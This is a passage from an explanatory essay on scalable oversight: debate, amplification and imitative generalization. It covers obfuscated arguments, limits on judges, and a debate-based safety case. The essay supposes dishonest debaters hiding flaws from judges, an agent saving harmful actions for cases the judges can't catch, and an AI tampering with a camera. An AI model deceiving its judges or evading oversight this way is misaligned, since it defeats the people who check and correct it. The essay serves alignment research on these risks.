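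Splitting the claim lets the judge check it, because a single example is easy. But the debaters now can't find the flaw. The opponent has to know which half contains the false report, and neither debater remembers its training data in that much detail.

Random checks would help more here than Barnes's description suggests. A claim about a success rate is robust, because it can be badly wrong only if many examples contradict it. Suppose a debater claims that a rule works 95% of the time and the true figure is 90%. If the claim were right, 400 random examples would contain about 380 successes. The true average is 360, with a standard deviation of 6, so the sample will almost certainly expose the error without relying on anyone's memory.

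However, this takes 400 checks for one rule, and Barnes complained that nobody can go back over the data whenever such a rule comes up. It also requires examples with known answers, and there may be hardly any for a fault that appears once in several million runs.

### What reading every leaf claim would fix

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* outlines one for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company. It compares debate with an idealized process called $M$, and this comparison gives us a way to separate the two failures. In $M$, the debaters write out every possible argument and counterargument, and human judges, or models that imitate them, rule on every path. Running $M$ would take too many resources to be feasible, but debate is supposed to reach the same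 answers with far fewer.

The safety case then depends on two separate claims:

- Debate gives nearly the same answers as $M$. Obfuscated arguments are the main threat here, since $M$ would examine the false leaf claim that a debate misses.
- The answers that $M$ gives are mostly true. Errors by the judges threaten this claim, since $M$ relies on the same judges.

In the obfuscated pull request, $M$ reads all 1,024 leaf claims and rejects the false one. With the memory-ordering bug, $M$ puts the disputed claim to the same engineer and gets the same wrong verdict, unless some line of argument leads to a statement that the engineer judges correctly. This suggests that the two failures have different causes.

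The safety case sketch covers only systematic errors, because random ones should average out during training. A systematic error may come from people or from a model that imitates them badly. Developers could look for human errors by running trial debates on questions with known answers, though the results might not carry over to questions whose answers are unknown. According to the sketch, good human input is likely to be one of the hardest requirements to meet. Its suggestions include better tools, a better choice of judges, and rules that let debaters block questions that people tend to get wrong.

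Knowledge learned from data contributes to both failures, even though the sketch separates them into two claims. The sketch lists such knowledge as an obstacle to training, because turning it into deductive arguments might require very large trees, and also as a reason to doubt $M$, because some truths may have no convincing deductive argument at all. Its example is research taste, the sense of which projects are worth trying. A dishonest debater has more places to hide a flaw in a very large tree, and the judge has nothing to confirm when a truth has no deductive argument.

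In this safety case, fragile arguments make the debate protocol less useful but not less safe, whereas a systematic error by the judges can lead the company to act on a false answer. The sketch therefore assumes the worst about any remaining errors, including that the agent may save its harmful actions for cases where the judges can't catch them. To limit the damage, it places the agent in an isolated data centre that the company resets after each run. Serious harm there should take more bad actions than the agent can get past the judges.

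### The same trouble without an opponent

Amplification, in full iterated distillation and amplification (IDA), is an older proposal of Christiano's that has no debaters. It works like this:

1. A person answers small questions, and developers train a model to imitate the answers.
2. The person takes on harder questions, passing parts of them to the model and combining what it returns.
3. Developers train a new model to imitate the person and the old model working together, and then repeat the process with the new model.

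Each repetition adds a level to the tree of questions that the model has learned to imitate. A commenter on Barnes and Christiano's post asked how obfuscation would affect this method. The reply was that the equivalent of an obfuscated argument is a split that includes questions the model can't answer. Without unpacking the whole tree, we can't always tell a tree with such a split and a wrong final answer from a good tree with a right one.

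In the pull request example, the person asks the model whether the cache always holds the latest record, and whether the change is safe if it does. The model knows neither answer, though it would have called the change dangerous if asked about it directly. If its best guess is "yes" both times, the person concludes that the change is safe, even though nobody has tried to deceive anyone.

Barnes told Filan that amplification has "basically the same set of limitations" as debate. If a dishonest debater had a winning strategy, she expected amplification to have a corresponding problem. She and Christiano mostly expected developers to train models with something closer to amplification, but they studied debate partly because it is easier to try out on people. A debate takes two debaters and a judge, while simulating amplification on a tree of 30 questions takes 30 people, so that no one sees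 the whole problem.

A model's knowledge can get lost even without a dishonest debater, whenever somebody splits the question in a way that doesn't match the form of that knowledge. A dishonest debater makes this worse by looking for such splits.

Barnes thought that debate would certainly suffer if models could find bad arguments that convince people, whereas amplification only might. This makes sense, because amplification trains a model to imitate people, while debate rewards it for convincing them. The problem of awkward splits is therefore more likely to carry over to amplification than the problem of judges who accept bad arguments.

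### What each remedy can do

The table compares the main remedies on the assumption that everything else stays the same.

| Remedy | Verifiable-flaw ceiling | Obfuscated arguments |
|---|---|---|
| More expert judges | Helps if a suitable expert exists, because the expert can confirm what the first judge couldn't | Helps little, because the expert will probably be shown a true leaf claim too |
| Explanation and teaching | Helps if the judge can learn enough in the time available | Helps little, because the critic can't explain a flaw it hasn't found |
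| Tools and formal proof | Helps if a tool can test the objection, though people must still check that it tests the right thing | Helps if someone can write the whole argument formally, because software then checks every step |
| Further recursion | Can help, because the dispute may narrow to something the judge understands | Usually hurts, because each split is another chance to hide the flaw |
| Writing the argument out | Doesn't help by itself, because the judge still can't assess the disputed step | Helps if the argument is short enough for the critic to check every line |
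| Probability estimates | Doesn't help, because the judge's verdict on the leaf claim still counts | Helps by removing the reward for hiding a flaw, but fragile honest arguments earn almost nothing either |
| Trusting what models generalize from data | Could help by giving the judge rules that the model has learned | Could help by giving the judge a reason to reject the claim before anyone finds the flaw |

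Most remedies work on only one of the failures, as we should expect if the immediate obstacles differ. Formal proof is an exception because it replaces both the search and the judge's verdict on each step. But as the cases from mathematics showed, it needs a formal statement that people have checked, and many questions about software don't have one.

Expert judges are the obvious remedy for the ceiling while experts still know more than the models. Elasky and colleagues' results suggest that a judge needs some minimum ability before debate helps. If a model knows more about processors than every specialist, the developer has to rely on teaching, tools or narrower questions instead.

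Teaching could also work on the model. Barnes suggested to Filan that people may lose track of their own reasoning because they have rarely needed to keep track of it. Debate rewards models for explaining themselves, so a model trained this way might learn to reason in a form that it and others can follow. Both failures would then be less likely to arise. But the same training rewards explanations that only sound right, and Barnes offered the idea as a hope, without evidence.

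A critic can use probability estimates to report exactly the information it has, but Barnes and Christiano found that separate estimates weren't enough. In the pull request, the reviewing model would put each statement at 50%, which doesn't show that they can't both be true. Barnes and Christiano therefore had debaters take earlier answers into account, so the reviewing model can put statement 1 at 50%, and statement 2 at 0% if statement 1 is true. The judge then has all the reviewing model's information about the flaw, but no reason to believe that model over the coding model. Prover-estimator debate ties rewards to the estimates, so the judge doesn't have to choose which model to believe.

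When a flaw is both hard to find and hard to confirm, $L(a-b)$ stays close to zero until the developer deals with both problems. So if a developer brings in specialists and sees no improvement, that doesn't show the specialists are useless, because the flaw they could confirm may not have been found yet.

### The price of recursion

Recursion is the one remedy in the table that can make the other failure worse. Splitting a claim gives the judge something smaller to assess, but the defender chooses how to split it, and the critic has to recognise which part contains the flaw. A critic who could point to a bug in the original code may not recognise it once the defender has divided the argument in an unfamiliar way.

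As a made-up example, suppose the critic always points to the real flaw at first, but the judge accepts true objections only 5 percentage points more often than false ones. The separation $L(a-b)$ is then 0.05. Suppose also that each split into two parts doubles the judge's margin until it reaches 80 points at the fourth split, and that the fifth split makes the judge perfect.

| Splits | Judge's margin, $a-b$ | Separation if the critic picks the right part 90% of the time | Separation if the critic guesses |
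|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.52 | 0.05 |
| 5 | 1.00 | 0.59 | 0.03 |
| 8 | 1.00 | 0.43 | 0.004 |

Recursion helps a lot when the critic usually recognises the right part, but only through the fifth split. After that, the judge can't improve any further, so more splits only give the critic more chances to go wrong. If the critic is guessing, recursion gains nothing, even while the judge is improving quickly. This suggests splitting a claim only until the judge can assess it, rather than as finely as possible.

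The judge also loses context. The safety case sketch warns that a debater may define a term differently in different subclaims, as happened with "the iceberg" in the physics debates. Each leaf claim can then be true in its own sense even if the whole argument is invalid. Even $M$ might miss this, because its judges rule on the leaf claims separately. Questioning a saved copy of the debater can expose the inconsistency, but prover-estimator debate has no rule that allows this.

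Having someone other than the defender choose the split wouldn't solve the problem. A dishonest critic could choose questions that an honest defender can't answer, and a neutral person might choose badly by accident, as in amplification. Barnes and Christiano thought researchers could either find a restricted class of arguments in which debaters reliably find the flaws, or find grounds for trusting what models learn from data without checking every case by debate.

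### Trusting what models learn from data

Imitative generalization is an attempt to find such grounds. Barnes explains it in *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)* (2021) with photographs of dogs. Suppose every husky in the training photos stands on snow. A model may learn that a husky is a large, fluffy, wolf-like dog, or it may learn that white pixels at the bottom of a photo mean "husky". Both rules fit the training photos perfectly, but only the first works when a husky stands on grass.

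People who know what dogs are would find the rule about white pixels absurd, even if they had never heard of huskies. Imitative generalization uses this judgement. Instead of training a model to label photos directly, it searches for written instructions $z$ that people find plausible and that lead people to the right labels. If $D$ is the set of training photos $x$ with their labels $y$, it looks for

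$$z^*=\arg\max_z\Big[\log P(z)+\sum_{(x,y)\in D}\log P(y\mid x,z)\Big].$$

Here $P(z)$ is how plausible people find the instructions before seeing the labels, and $P(y\mid x,z)$ is the probability they would give to label $y$ after reading the instructions. If both husky rules fit the photos equally well but people consider the one about pixels a thousand times less plausible, the search selects the one that describes the dog. People then use the best instructions to label new photos, and a model learns to imitate them. In practice, models would also imitate people's plausibility ratings during the search, since nobody could rate millions of candidates by hand.

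The same approach could in principle help with both failures in code review, because knowledge learned from data contributes to both. The instructions might include a rule that, on certain processors, other threads can see two writes in the opposite order. The engineer could then confirm the memory-ordering objection by applying this rule, which had already predicted past faults. The instructions might also describe the kind of change that usually corrupts data. In the obfuscated case, this would give the judge evidence against the whole claim even if nobody found the false part.

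The instructions are hard to write because text containing everything an image model knows would be extremely long, and there is no efficient way to search through possible texts. Barnes suggests using a neural network with notes about what its parts detect, such as pointed ears or fluffy coats. People could then leave the details to the network and check whether the parts fit together sensibly.

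The notes could be wrong, though. If someone labels the snow detector "husky detector", it works just as well on the training photos. A person would have to notice that it doesn't use the ears, tail or coat. That may be possible with dogs, which people understand well, but it may be much harder with proteins.

An instruction to copy the output of a large neural network fits any training data perfectly. Barnes told Filan that only people's sense of what is plausible counts against it, and that it was unclear how to make a more informative instruction win. She didn't think anyone yet had a version that would work.

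Imitative generalization doesn't remove the need for debate either. Barnes expects people to need debate or amplification to use very long instructions. The debaters could then disagree about what the instructions imply, and the judge would again depend on a critic to find the mistake and would have to be able to recognise it.

ARC concludes that combining debate, amplification and imitative generalization doesn't solve the problem of latent knowledge in the worst case, even if researchers could answer every other objection to them. The AI guarding the diamond might tamper with the camera using a fact missing from the best explanation people can afford. *Surprised by ELK report's counterexample to Debate, IDA* objects that this is only a complaint about cost, since the owner of one diamond could pay for a more expensive system or have two models debate each action before the AI takes it.

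That is a fair reply for one diamond, but the post accepts that cost could matter a great deal when AI companies are competing, since a company that spends several times as much on oversight may fall behind one that doesn't. Spending more also helps more with obfuscation than with the ceiling, because a company can buy computing power to search a longer argument but may not be able to hire a judge who understands what the search finds.
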